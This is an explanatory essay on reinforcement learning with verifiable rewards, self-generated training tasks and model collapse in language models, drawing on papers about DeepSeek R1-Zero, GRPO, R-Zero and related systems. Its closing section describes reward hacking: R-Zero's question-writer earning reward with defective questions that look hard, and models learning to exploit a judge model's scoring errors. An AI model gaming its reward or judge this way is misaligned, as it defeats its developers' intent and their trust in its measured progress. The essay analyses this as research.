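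In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao describes the models' record on open problems as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". If a computer checks every attempt, failures like these waste computation but not a mathematician's time.

### What people still supplied

People wrote the million problems that AlphaProof practiced on, though it did not need human solutions to them. People also wrote the text its network first learned from, the proofs in Mathlib, and the examples that taught Gemini to translate problems into Lean. DeepMind's experts added about 100 elementary theorems and some new tactics to fill gaps in Lean's library. Google DeepMind says that AlphaProof would have been impossible without the contributors to Lean and Mathlib. AlphaZero, by contrast, needed little from people beyond the rules of the game.

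The library also limits which problems such a system can attempt. Mathlib contains roughly two million lines of code, but it lacks the definitions Kontorovich would need to state in Lean most of the theorems that interest him. He thinks research mathematics is growing faster than the formal libraries, and that the libraries will never catch up unless AI does much of the translation.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of formal mathematics with language models, cites a paper by Josef Urban on producing 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks. That is about 6 percent of the length of Mathlib, but a line count doesn't measure the work Mathlib's maintainers must do to make definitions from different fields compatible.

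People give AlphaEvolve a pretrained model, a starting program and, most importantly, a scoring function. If that function rewards the wrong thing, the search will find programs that are good at the wrong thing. An afternoon is enough to write a suitable function for finding a faster way to multiply matrices, but there is no obvious way to write one for finding a better theory of matrices.

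## Does reinforcement learning add new ability or bring out what the base model had?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mostly makes a model reliable at problems its base model could already solve occasionally. Given enough attempts, the base model can often match the trained model on short problems, but it can't on long tasks because small gains in reliability multiply across the steps. Researchers disagree about whether the result counts as a new ability.

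If RLVR can only bring out abilities a model gained in pretraining, the limits of pretraining still apply to the trained model. But if RLVR can add abilities, human text is only a starting point, as human games were for AlphaGo Master.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, is a well-documented example of RLVR at large scale. DeepSeek started from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual stage of training it to imitate worked solutions, because the researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer. Software checked the answer against an answer key or ran the model's code against tests. It rewarded correct answers and use of the requested format, but did not score the reasoning.

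In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compared each answer with the others to the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, Aᵢ is that answer's advantage, and the mean and standard deviation cover the rewards for all 16 answers. Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

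Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of the 16 are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87 and the others get −0.26. GRPO therefore reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one. It also limits how far a single update can move the model, and penalises drift from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

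*DeepSeek-R1* reports that over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent with one attempt per problem, and that a vote among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7 percent. The model's answers grew much longer as it learned to check its work, and some of the gain depended on having room to do this. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200, both the score and the length of the answers jumped.

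A fivefold gain in single-attempt score may not reflect new ability. A model that fails a problem 84 times in 100 may still be able to solve it, and the score can't distinguish that model from one that never could.

### Why an unsolved problem teaches nothing

If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The question then has no effect on training through its rewards. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, prove that a group of answers gives a useful signal only if some are right and some are wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, a group of G independent answers is mixed with probability

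1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

If a model has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 16 attempts will almost certainly include a right answer. That probability falls to 15 percent when the chance per attempt is 1 percent, and to 1.6 percent when it is 0.1 percent. R1-Zero went through its questions only 1.6 times on average, or about 26 attempts at each. If its chance of solving a problem had stayed at 0.1 percent throughout training, it would probably never have produced a right answer to learn from.

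That chance can rise, however, because one set of parameters handles every problem. Practice on easier problems can make success on a harder one more likely, until the model solves it for the first time. Developers can also search more thoroughly for that first success, as DeepSearch does by running a tree search during training. Much of the disagreement about RLVR is over how much a model can improve this way.

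### Counting problems instead of attempts

To find out what a model can solve at all, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. A problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt contributes

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Making exactly k attempts at each problem would give a noisy result. Researchers instead make a larger number, n, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

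pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For example, if one of ten attempts at a problem is correct, a random five of the ten will include it half the time, so the estimate of pass@5 for that problem is 0.5. The final score is the average of these estimates over all problems.

A model can get better at pass@1 and worse at pass@256 in the same training run. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes one much easier for the model while removing a small chance of solving the other:

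| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First problem, chance per attempt | 2% | 60% |
| Second problem, chance per attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 1.5% | 30% |
| Average pass@256 | 95.9% | 50% |

The trained model is 20 times as likely to be right on a single attempt. But with 48 or more attempts, the untrained model does better, because it can still solve both problems. Someone who asks a chatbot one question would prefer the trained model, while a laboratory that can check thousands of attempts automatically might prefer the untrained one.

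### The base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern by comparing real models before and after RLVR. They used versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The tests included six sets of mathematics problems, several sets of programming tasks, and mathematics questions with images. They started from base models for mathematics, and from models with some post-training for programming and images.

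The models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Two models with strong AIME results started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but also lost the lead eventually.

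Yue and colleagues then checked which problems the models solved. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model found at least one right answer to 23 of the 30 problems. The trained version did so for 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not.

Their explanation is that a language model can't explore as freely as AlphaGo Zero did. There are so many possible texts that the search for a right answer has to be guided by what the base model is likely to write, and answers it is very unlikely to write are usually nonsense and get no reward. Training therefore rewards answers that the base model was already likely to give.

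The size of the effect varies more than Yue and colleagues' headline claim suggests. They also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with six algorithms. On MATH-500, all six trained models were still slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts, scoring 96.4 to 97.4 percent against its 96.2. On a harder set, three were slightly ahead and three behind. The firmer finding is that the trained models' lead at one attempt, about 75 percent against 34.5 on MATH-500, almost disappeared at 256.

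### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A base model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 percent chance of including the right one. If the successes that came only after many attempts were lucky guesses, they wouldn't be evidence of ability.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the problems that each model solved less than 5 percent of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems the base model solved, and for 23 of the trained model's 25. On the AIME, after removing problems that the model could guess without reasoning, they found sound reasoning for five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the trained model's six. The programming results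 give further support, because the base models also caught up with the trained models there, and code can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck.

How sound the reasoning is depends on how strictly one reads it. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct asks how many of 900 residents own all four items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right. The method is valid, so this is more than a guess, but a teacher would mark it down. One would also expect a model that has the ability but applies it unreliably to get most steps right and some badly wrong.

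Yue and colleagues also offer weaker evidence from a test on only two problems. They measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, and found it well within the range for answers the base model writes itself.

### Where a teacher comes in

By contrast, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model distilled from R1 by training on its written answers, scored well above its base model however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher can give a model new ways of reasoning, but current RLVR cannot.

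That is a fair conclusion about the small model, but an experiment on that model can't show where the reasoning of its teacher, R1, came from. R1 owed much of its skill to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3-Base may already have been able to reason this way on occasion, or the training may have created an ability it lacked.

Cai and colleagues combined a small amount of teaching with RLVR. They first had a model attempt each training problem up to 256 times and recorded when it first succeeded. In each round, they then chose between 20 and 43 problems at or just beyond the edge of what the model could solve and trained it on a stronger model's solutions to them. Finally, they trained it with ordinary GRPO on a range of problems suited to its level. They did this for three rounds with five models.

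With the teaching, average pass@256 on two years of AIME problems and MATH-500 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while RLVR without it lowered the average by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the starting models failed all 256 attempts on 538 problems. After training, the models could solve 226 of these but could no longer solve 38 problems they had solved before.

A few dozen examples seem to help a lot, but the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning adds ability on its own, because the key solutions came from a teacher. Cai and colleagues also don't report a version trained with the teaching but without the reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

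Their starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from a later version of R1, scored zero on the 2024 AIME with one attempt. The smaller, older R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 55.5 percent in DeepSeek's own tests. If the settings prevented models from finishing their answers, some of the improvement may have come from learning to work within those settings.

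### Why training loses problems

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) proposes an explanation for the lost problems. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, a group of eight answers contains no correct answer 92 percent of the time. The paper argues that these failed groups do no direct harm, since their advantages are zero, and that the harm comes from training on other problems. That training makes the model more confident in general, so the rare right answer can become too improbable to appear before GRPO has had a chance to reward it.

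As a simple remedy, Zhou took the problems that the base model failed in all eight attempts and, on those, trained the model only to stay close to the base model. Pass@256 on a set of olympiad-style problems was reportedly 73.0 percent, compared with 69.1 for the base model and 68.3 for ordinary GRPO.

The explanation is plausible, but these numbers need independent confirmation. For the base model and the first GRPO run, the single-attempt and 256-attempt scores exactly match those of Yue and colleagues on both benchmarks, although the paper describes a longer run with larger batches than theirs. The paper also reports an average of 654 lost problems within one category but only 201 across all categories, which is impossible if both counts cover the same problems.

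Longer training made these losses worse in one experiment. Yue and colleagues trained a model for 450 steps, and its pass@256 on new problems fell from 68.3 percent at step 150 to 63.9 percent at the end. But according to Cai and colleagues' summary of *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), longer and carefully controlled reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

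The two findings are compatible. Yue and colleagues used only 2,000 training problems. Between steps 150 and 450, the model's single-attempt score rose by 16.4 points on those problems but by 3.2 on new ones, probably because it was memorising. Repeated training on a small set of problems is a poor test of longer training on a large, varied set.

### Reliability that compounds

Suppose a task takes 200 steps, every step has to be right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task with probability 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 0.7 in a billion. At 99 percent per step, the probability rises to 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. A small improvement on each step can therefore turn a task the model would almost never complete into one it will probably complete within several attempts.

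The length of the task decides whether extra attempts can make up for lower reliability:

| Steps in the task | 90% per step, one attempt | 90% per step, 256 attempts | 99% per step, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| 20 | 12% | Over 99.9% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 73% | 61% |
| 200 | 0.00000007% | 0.00002% | 13% |

For tasks of up to about 50 steps, the less reliable model does as well or better if it can try 256 times and someone can recognise a right answer. At 200 steps, it would need around a billion attempts to have an even chance of success. So even if training has had the same effect on every step, it will tend to look as if it added new ability on benchmarks made of long tasks, and as if the base model already had the ability on benchmarks made of short problems.

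In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with invented systems of algebra that could not have appeared in pretraining data. In one of them, each element is a string of three letters, and combining two elements means adding the letters' positions in the alphabet and wrapping round after Z. With A counted as zero, ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB. Training used only single operations like this one, while the test problems required two to five in a row.

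Before training, a model failed some test problems on all 128 attempts. After training, it solved 22.6 percent of those problems at least one time in eight, and its average success rate on that 22.6 percent was about 60 percent. Accuracy on the long problems also correlated with the product of the accuracies on their steps (correlations between 0.69 and 0.96), which is consistent with the compounding argument.

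Wang and colleagues count this as new ability because they define a model as incapable of solving a problem if it never does so despite exhaustive sampling. But 128 attempts are not exhaustive. In their illustration, a model with a 30 percent chance on each of five steps has a 0.24 percent chance of solving the problem. It would fail all 128 attempts about three times in four, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 2,000. Some of the problems that became easy after training may therefore have been solvable before it, but too rarely to show up in 128 attempts.

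The same training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously mastered, though Qwen models were mostly unaffected. GRPO maximises the average reward, so a model can get worse at one kind of problem if it improves more on another.

Whether greater reliability counts as new ability depends partly on whether each step can be checked. A base model that is right 90 percent of the time at each step could complete the 200-step task if something checked every step and let it try again. It would need only about 222 single-step attempts in total. In that sense, the base model already had the ability but lacked a checker. Lean can check formal proofs, but nothing comparable exists for most long tasks, so in practice the trained model can do something that the base model can't.

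Reasoning models may be more reliable partly because they check their own work. A model that gets 90 percent of steps right would get 99 percent right if it corrected nine out of ten of its mistakes without adding new ones. R1-Zero's rechecking could have this effect, although nobody has shown that it accounts for most of the gain in reliability.

Greater reliability, like voting among human sources, could let a model outperform every human on long tasks using only steps that people taught it, but it can't add a step that the base model never takes.

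### Borrowing four percent of the tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied what training adds by having a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model write answers together with a version they had trained with GRPO. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the base model got 10.0 percent right with one attempt and the trained model got 19.3 percent.

At each token, the researchers sampled from the base model unless the two models' most likely choices differed, in which case they used the trained model's choice. The trained model supplied about 4 percent of the tokens, and the combination scored 18.4 percent, recovering 90.5 percent of the gain from training (95 percent interval, 77.0 to 108.6).

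This result doesn't show that training adds very little. A weak chess player who took a grandmaster's move whenever they disagreed would play nearly as well as the grandmaster, however rarely they disagreed. It is more informative that the two models prefer different next tokens only 4 percent of the time. The gain therefore comes from relatively few decisions, though that is still about 250 per answer, since the answers averaged 6,217 tokens.

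Some of those decisions look trivial. The trained model begins its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score from 10.0 to 13.2 percent, about a third of the total gain. The word probably steers the base model towards a kind of careful solution that it could already write, so this part of the gain can hardly be new mathematical ability.

The trained model's later choices contributed more than its opening and were harder to imitate. Keeping the same opening and borrowing those later choices added another 5.2 points. Using the base model's own most likely token at the same places gave less than a third of that gain. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at certain points, to imitate the trained model's pauses, cut its score to 4.5 percent. Most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words. The trained model seems to have learned when it is useful to pause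 or change approach, and no simple rule reproduced this.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning only exaggerates the base model's preferences. They used a sampling method that favours answers with a high overall probability under the base model. It recovered between 18 and 27 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500 with three pairs of models, and brought no consistent gain on the AIME. This counts against the simplest version of the sharpening view. Unlike reinforcement learning, which favours correct answers, the method favours typical ones, and these are often wrong on hard problems. The method also left more answers unfinished, so a better sampler might recover more.

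With 256 attempts, the base and trained models solved almost the same share of the problems, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The combination did better than either:

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model had apparently learned choices that help with problems it no longer solves when it writes alone, so its own pass@256 understates what it learned. At 256 attempts, the advantage over the base model is less certain than the advantage over the trained model, because the interval for the base model comparison just includes zero. Running both models at every token also takes more compute than running one. Zhang and colleagues note that these results don't show that training creates lines of reasoning the base model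 could never produce.

### From small models to frontier training

All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the researchers' own training runs were short. The 450-step run by Yue and colleagues produced about 460,000 answers. DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero in early 2025 produced almost 12 times as many answers, on roughly 100 times as many questions. A longer run on more varied problems gives a model more chances to solve something for the first time and build on it.

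Frontier models are also trained in ways these experiments leave out. They run code, use tools, read the results and try again, so during an attempt they can get information that the base model didn't have. Yue and colleagues suggest this kind of training as a possible way past the limit they found.

However, the mechanism behind the sharpening view applies to models of any size. GRPO learns nothing from the rewards on a problem when every attempt fails. A better base model fails less often, which may be why OpenAI began solving long-standing mathematical problems one after another only after it switched to a model with a lower pretraining loss. The timing fits the view that the base model determines much of what reinforcement learning can achieve, though OpenAI may have changed other things at the same time.

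Even if each reinforcement learning run were limited by its base model, a series of runs might exceed the first model's limit. Developers can train the next base model partly on answers that an earlier model found through reinforcement learning. Successes that were rare in the earlier model would then be common in the new one, which could find new rare ones. This would be a form of expert iteration, with each generation of models as one round. It also means that finding an ability in a recent base model is weaker evidence that the ability came from human data, because the model may have learned it from another model's answers.

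A decisive test would need problems that appeared after pretraining ended and whose solutions can't be guessed, such as formal proofs or programs with thorough tests. The problems should vary in length, so that compounding shows up as a wider gap between the base and trained models on longer problems. The trained model should not have learned from a stronger model.

The base model should then get as many attempts as the training used. For R1-Zero that is 5.3 million answers, or 53,000 attempts at each of 100 problems, enough to find almost any solution with a probability above one in 10,000 per attempt. If the base model still missed problems that the trained model regularly solved, researchers could give it the trained model's solutions up to each step and measure how often it continued correctly. If it usually continued correctly at every step, training had added reliability. If it failed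 at the same step thousands of times and no other route worked, training had probably added an idea that the base model lacked.

DeepSeek has published the weights of both V3-Base and R1-Zero, so a well-funded outside group could run this test on them. It would reveal more about frontier training than another comparison of 7-billion-parameter models.

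## Can a model improve by setting and judging its own tasks?

A model can improve by solving problems it wrote and marking its own answers, but usually for only a few rounds. One well-known system improved for three rounds, but by the tenth it performed worse than it had at the start. The systems that kept improving for longer had outside help, such as labels from a stronger model or a program that runs code.

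If a model can teach itself, the improvement might come from new information that its training data doesn't imply, such as the result of an experiment. It might also come from computation, if the model works out something its existing knowledge implies and then trains on the result. AlphaZero needed only computation, because the rules of Go determine which moves are good.

A proof checker is an intermediate case. Its verdict follows from the rules of logic, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from it, but a real model makes mistakes and can learn from the verdict which of its proofs contain them.

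A result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what a model can learn from its own output. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let X be whether an untested drug works, Y the model's parameters, and Z the text the model writes. If the parameters contain a tenth of a bit of information about the drug, the text can't contain more than that, however long the model thinks. The inequality is much less of an obstacle in mathematics, where the axioms already imply the theorems.

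### When judging is easier than producing

A model can improve by marking its own answers only if it judges answers better than it produces them. Yudkowsky's list of primes shows why this is possible. Finding the factors of 8,633 by trying the primes in order takes 24 divisions, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication.

The amount by which a model judges answers better than it produces them is its generation-verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured it by having a model f write many answers and a verifier g decide which to keep:

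gap(f, g) = accuracy of the answers g keeps − accuracy of all the answers f wrote

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. Suppose it answers correctly 40 percent of the time, and when it judges its answers, it keeps 80 percent of the right ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 right and 12 wrong, so 73 percent of the kept answers are right and the gap is 33 points. If it kept right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, and training on the kept answers would not make it more accurate.

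Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly every checking method, even though they solved some of the problems. Larger models did better, and when models explained their judgement before scoring, the gap, measured as a share of the possible improvement, rose steadily with the computing power used in pretraining.

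The researchers also had some models check the work of others. A stronger verifier increased the gap, but a stronger writer reduced it, because its mistakes were harder to spot. The second result is a problem for anyone who hopes to have people or weaker models mark a superhuman system's work.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. These are results for two Qwen-2 models, using the better of two checking thresholds for the trivia questions:

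| Task | Model size | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 7 billion parameters | 29.1% | 0.8 points |
| Trivia questions | 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points |
| 4 × 4 sudoku | 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 4 × 4 sudoku | 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

A model can't reason its way to a fact it never learned, so checking its own answers to trivia questions hardly helps. Even a task that is easy to check in principle may be hard for a particular model to check. Checking a finished sudoku grid only requires comparing a few numbers. The larger model could nearly triple its sudoku accuracy by discarding the solutions it judged wrong, but the smaller model gained nothing.

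### Why the gap closes

Song and colleagues then repeated the process on school arithmetic. They trained four models on the answers they had kept, then had the models write and check new ones. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Some of the smaller models' first-round improvement came from learning to put the answer in the required format rather than from getting better at arithmetic.

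The earlier example suggests why the gap closes. Suppose the model always accepts the same 12 wrong answers. Once it has trained on the answers it accepts, it writes only answers it accepts, so checking them again removes nothing and its accuracy stays at 73 percent. If its checking errors were independent each time, another round would raise its accuracy to 91 percent.

The model in the example also rejected 8 of its 40 right answers, and training makes those answers less likely to appear again. Song and colleagues saw signs of this loss. Over the rounds, the models became more likely to solve a problem when given a few attempts but less likely when given many. The researchers suspect that the models failed to recognise rare right answers and settled on wrong ones instead.

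Different ways of checking make different mistakes, so combining them can help. For the largest Qwen-2 model, the gap was 2.5 points with the best single check and 3.7 when an answer had to pass three checks. Combining checks delays the problem but doesn't remove it, because some wrong answers will pass all three.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) proposes forecasting a decline by tracking what it calls learnable information gain, the part of the information extracted in each round that the model can absorb and that improves its performance. The paper also treats writing and solving problems as one system, since a fault in either can spoil the other.

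### What sharpening can achieve

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) offer a theory of how a model can improve without new information. The model may have to sample many answers to find one it rates highly. Training can make it produce such an answer on the first try, a process they call sharpening.

In the simplest version, the model rates an answer by the probability it gives to the whole text. The highest-rated answer can differ from the one the model would produce by always choosing the most likely next token. Suppose an answer starts with A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent of the time, and that A has two equally likely continuations while B has only one. Choosing the most likely first token leads to an answer with a probability of 30 percent, but the answer that starts with B has a probability of 40 percent.

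Let y*(x) be the answer to question x that the original model π considers most likely. A new model π̂ is sharpened if

P[π̂(y*(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ] ≥ 1 − ε

This means that, on all but a fraction ε of questions, it gives that answer with a probability of at least 1 − δ. One way to get there is to sample many answers to each question, keep the most likely one and train on it. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples this needs grows in proportion to

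C = E[1 / π(y*(x) | x)]

where E is the average over questions. If the original model gives its most likely answer 1 percent of the time, C is 100. At 0.01 percent, C is 10,000, so the method needs 100 times as many samples. In the worst case, no method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities can avoid this cost. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely answers can sometimes avoid it, but the proof for that method requires the most likely answer to lead the others by a clear margin.

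The proof for the sampling method assumes that the network can represent the result of choosing the most likely of many samples, and that likely answers are good ones. But sharpening, like a low temperature, makes a popular misconception even more common in the model's answers.

In the experiments, more likely answers were often better. Choosing the most likely of 50 samples beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task. Training on the answers chosen this way raised one small model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 19 percent relative to always choosing the most likely token, but by only 2 percent on school arithmetic. In some other cases, taking more samples lowered accuracy because the most likely answers were short and left out the reasoning.

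### Models that write their own problems

Sharpening requires someone to supply the questions. A model that writes its own questions could keep making them harder as it improves, much as AlphaZero's opponent improved whenever AlphaZero did.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model write and solve programming puzzles. The model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. Python checks the answers.

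The model gets a reward for writing a puzzle as well as for solving one. The reward for writing is 1 − p, where p is the fraction of the model's attempts that solve the puzzle, but it is zero if every attempt fails. For example, the reward is 0.875 for a puzzle the model solves one time in eight and 0.5 for one it solves half the time. This encourages the model to write puzzles that are hard but possible. The only example the researchers provided at the start was a program that returns its input unchanged.

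Larger models gained more from this training. On standard tests of programming and mathematics, the average score rose from 35.0 to 40.7 percent for a coding model with 3 billion parameters, from 40.2 to 50.4 percent for one with 7 billion, and from 40.1 to 53.3 percent for one with 14 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. On tests resembling the models' own puzzles, the smallest model seemed to level off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps.

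The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training. The models had already learned from an enormous amount of text and code written by people, and Python supplied a correct answer to every puzzle.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by doing without Python. It trains two copies of a model, one to write mathematics questions and the other to solve them. The solver attempts each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The questioner gets the highest reward when half the attempts agree with that answer, which is supposed to mean that the question is moderately hard.

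### Why R-Zero got worse

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds on a model with 4 billion parameters. The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.2 to 49.1 percent by the third round, then fell to 34.6 percent by the tenth.

Many of the questions could not be answered because they contradicted themselves or left out necessary information. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, to assess 200 questions from each round. It classified 76.5 percent as valid in the first round but only 39.5 percent in the fifth.

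R-Zero's method of selecting questions made this worse. It keeps questions on which 30 to 80 percent of the solver's attempts agree. A question with two natural readings can split the attempts in half, which earns the questioner the highest reward. Only about 28 percent of the questions that R-Zero kept in the fifth round were valid.

Li and colleagues tested whether invalid questions were doing harm by training the model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. In one version, GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired the 507 invalid questions. The model reached 49.9 percent with the repaired set and 46.5 percent with the original. Repairing questions also gives the model more valid questions to learn from, so the difference doesn't show how much harm the invalid ones did. A third run on only the valid questions would have helped to separate the two effects.

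The answers also got worse. By the tenth round, the solver's most common answer was right on only about 2 percent of the valid questions, as graded by GPT-5.6 Sol. R-Zero used these most common answers as its answer key, so the key was almost entirely wrong, and R-Zero had no outside check to reveal the errors.

Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reject invalid questions, using examples labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol. A frozen copy of the base model then compares each new question with eight others and rejects it if any is essentially the same problem. A new question has about a 43 percent chance of passing this check if 10 percent of the other questions match it, and about a 6 percent chance if 30 percent do.

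R-Quest reached its best score, 51.9 percent, in the tenth round, but more than half of its total gain of 5.75 points came in the first, when it passed R-Zero's peak of 49.1 percent. Rounds six to ten raised its best score by only 0.3 points, from 51.6 percent. R-Quest is therefore good evidence that a system can avoid getting worse, but much weaker evidence that it can keep improving.

### What other systems take from outside

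Most of the other successors also have outside help. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes R-Few, which uses labelled examples, and SPICE, which gets its questions and answers from documents. The paper's own system, DiagEvo, records the causes of repeated mistakes and writes new questions about them. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a model to answer questions with a search engine, which gives it access to facts it may never have learned.

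*MM-Zero* (2026) applies the idea to models that work with images, using software to draw the pictures for its questions. Performance was still improving at round five, two rounds after R-Zero's peak, but the experiment ended there, so we can't tell whether the gains would have continued for ten rounds. The smallest model gained the least, perhaps because the software could draw only about 40 percent of its pictures, compared with 70 percent for the larger models.

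The scores below come from different tests, so only the changes within each row are comparable:

| System and model size | Help after pretraining | Starting score | Best score | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, 7 billion | Python | 40.2% | 50.4% | Still improving after 200 steps on similar puzzles |
| R-Zero, 4 billion | None | 46.2% | 49.1% | Peaked in round 3, then fell to 34.6% |
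| R-Quest, 4 billion | Labels from GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | 51.9% | Almost flat from round 5 to round 10 |
| MM-Zero, 8 billion | Drawing software | 50.7% | 56.6% | Still improving in round 5 |

### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before. Later models lost the rarer patterns in the original text, and their output became increasingly distorted. People often cite this effect, called model collapse, as proof that training on a model's own output must fail.

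The main cause is sampling error that accumulates over generations. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 uses a particular expression, and the next model trains on a sample of 1,000 sentences. There is a 37 percent chance that the sample doesn't contain the expression, in which case the next model will probably never use it. The same can happen in every generation, so rare expressions tend to disappear. Each model's errors also pass into the next model's training data.

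Keeping the original data prevents most of this. If the expression appears once per 1,000 sentences in the original text, and that text makes up a tenth of each training set, the expression will appear at least once per 10,000 sentences in every generation's training set. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor deterioration when they kept a tenth of the original data. R-Quest similarly mixes some of its original labelled questions into every round.

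Filtering the new data also helps. If a model proves a theorem on 10 percent of its attempts, training it on every attempt should leave its success rate at about 10 percent. Training it only on proofs that a checker accepts pushes the rate towards 100 percent. Song and colleagues describe a reliable verifier as one of the most effective ways to prevent collapse.

Model collapse is therefore weak evidence against search with a sound verifier. AlphaZero trained entirely on games it played against itself and kept improving, because each game's winner could be determined from the rules. The models in the collapse experiment were trained on their predecessors' output without any such check.

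A sound verifier still doesn't guarantee variety, because a proof checker will accept the same easy theorem every time it is submitted. In R-Zero, the five most common types of problem rose from 17 percent of the training questions in the first round to 69 percent in the fifth. Checking the answers more carefully would not have prevented this. R-Quest kept the share to 24 percent in the fifth round. Making its novelty test stricter increased variety further but lowered the mathematics scores, perhaps because the stricter test also rejected harder versions of familiar problems.

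### When the judge is a model

Reward hacking happens when a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. R-Zero's questioner did this by writing defective questions that looked difficult. The danger is greater when another model is the judge, because the system can learn to exploit any mistake in the judge's scoring.

Suppose a judge's score is the true quality of an answer plus an independent error, and quality and error vary equally. If we choose an answer that scores two points above average, we should expect it to be only one point better than average, with error accounting for the other point. Training can widen this gap, because it can teach a model to exploit a consistent error, such as the judge's preference for confident language, in every answer.

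Keeping the judge fixed also limits how much a model can improve. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *J-Zero* that once a model has learned every distinction its judge can make, it learns nothing from further training. Silver and Sutton expect a similar limit when human experts judge answers, but here the judge is a network.

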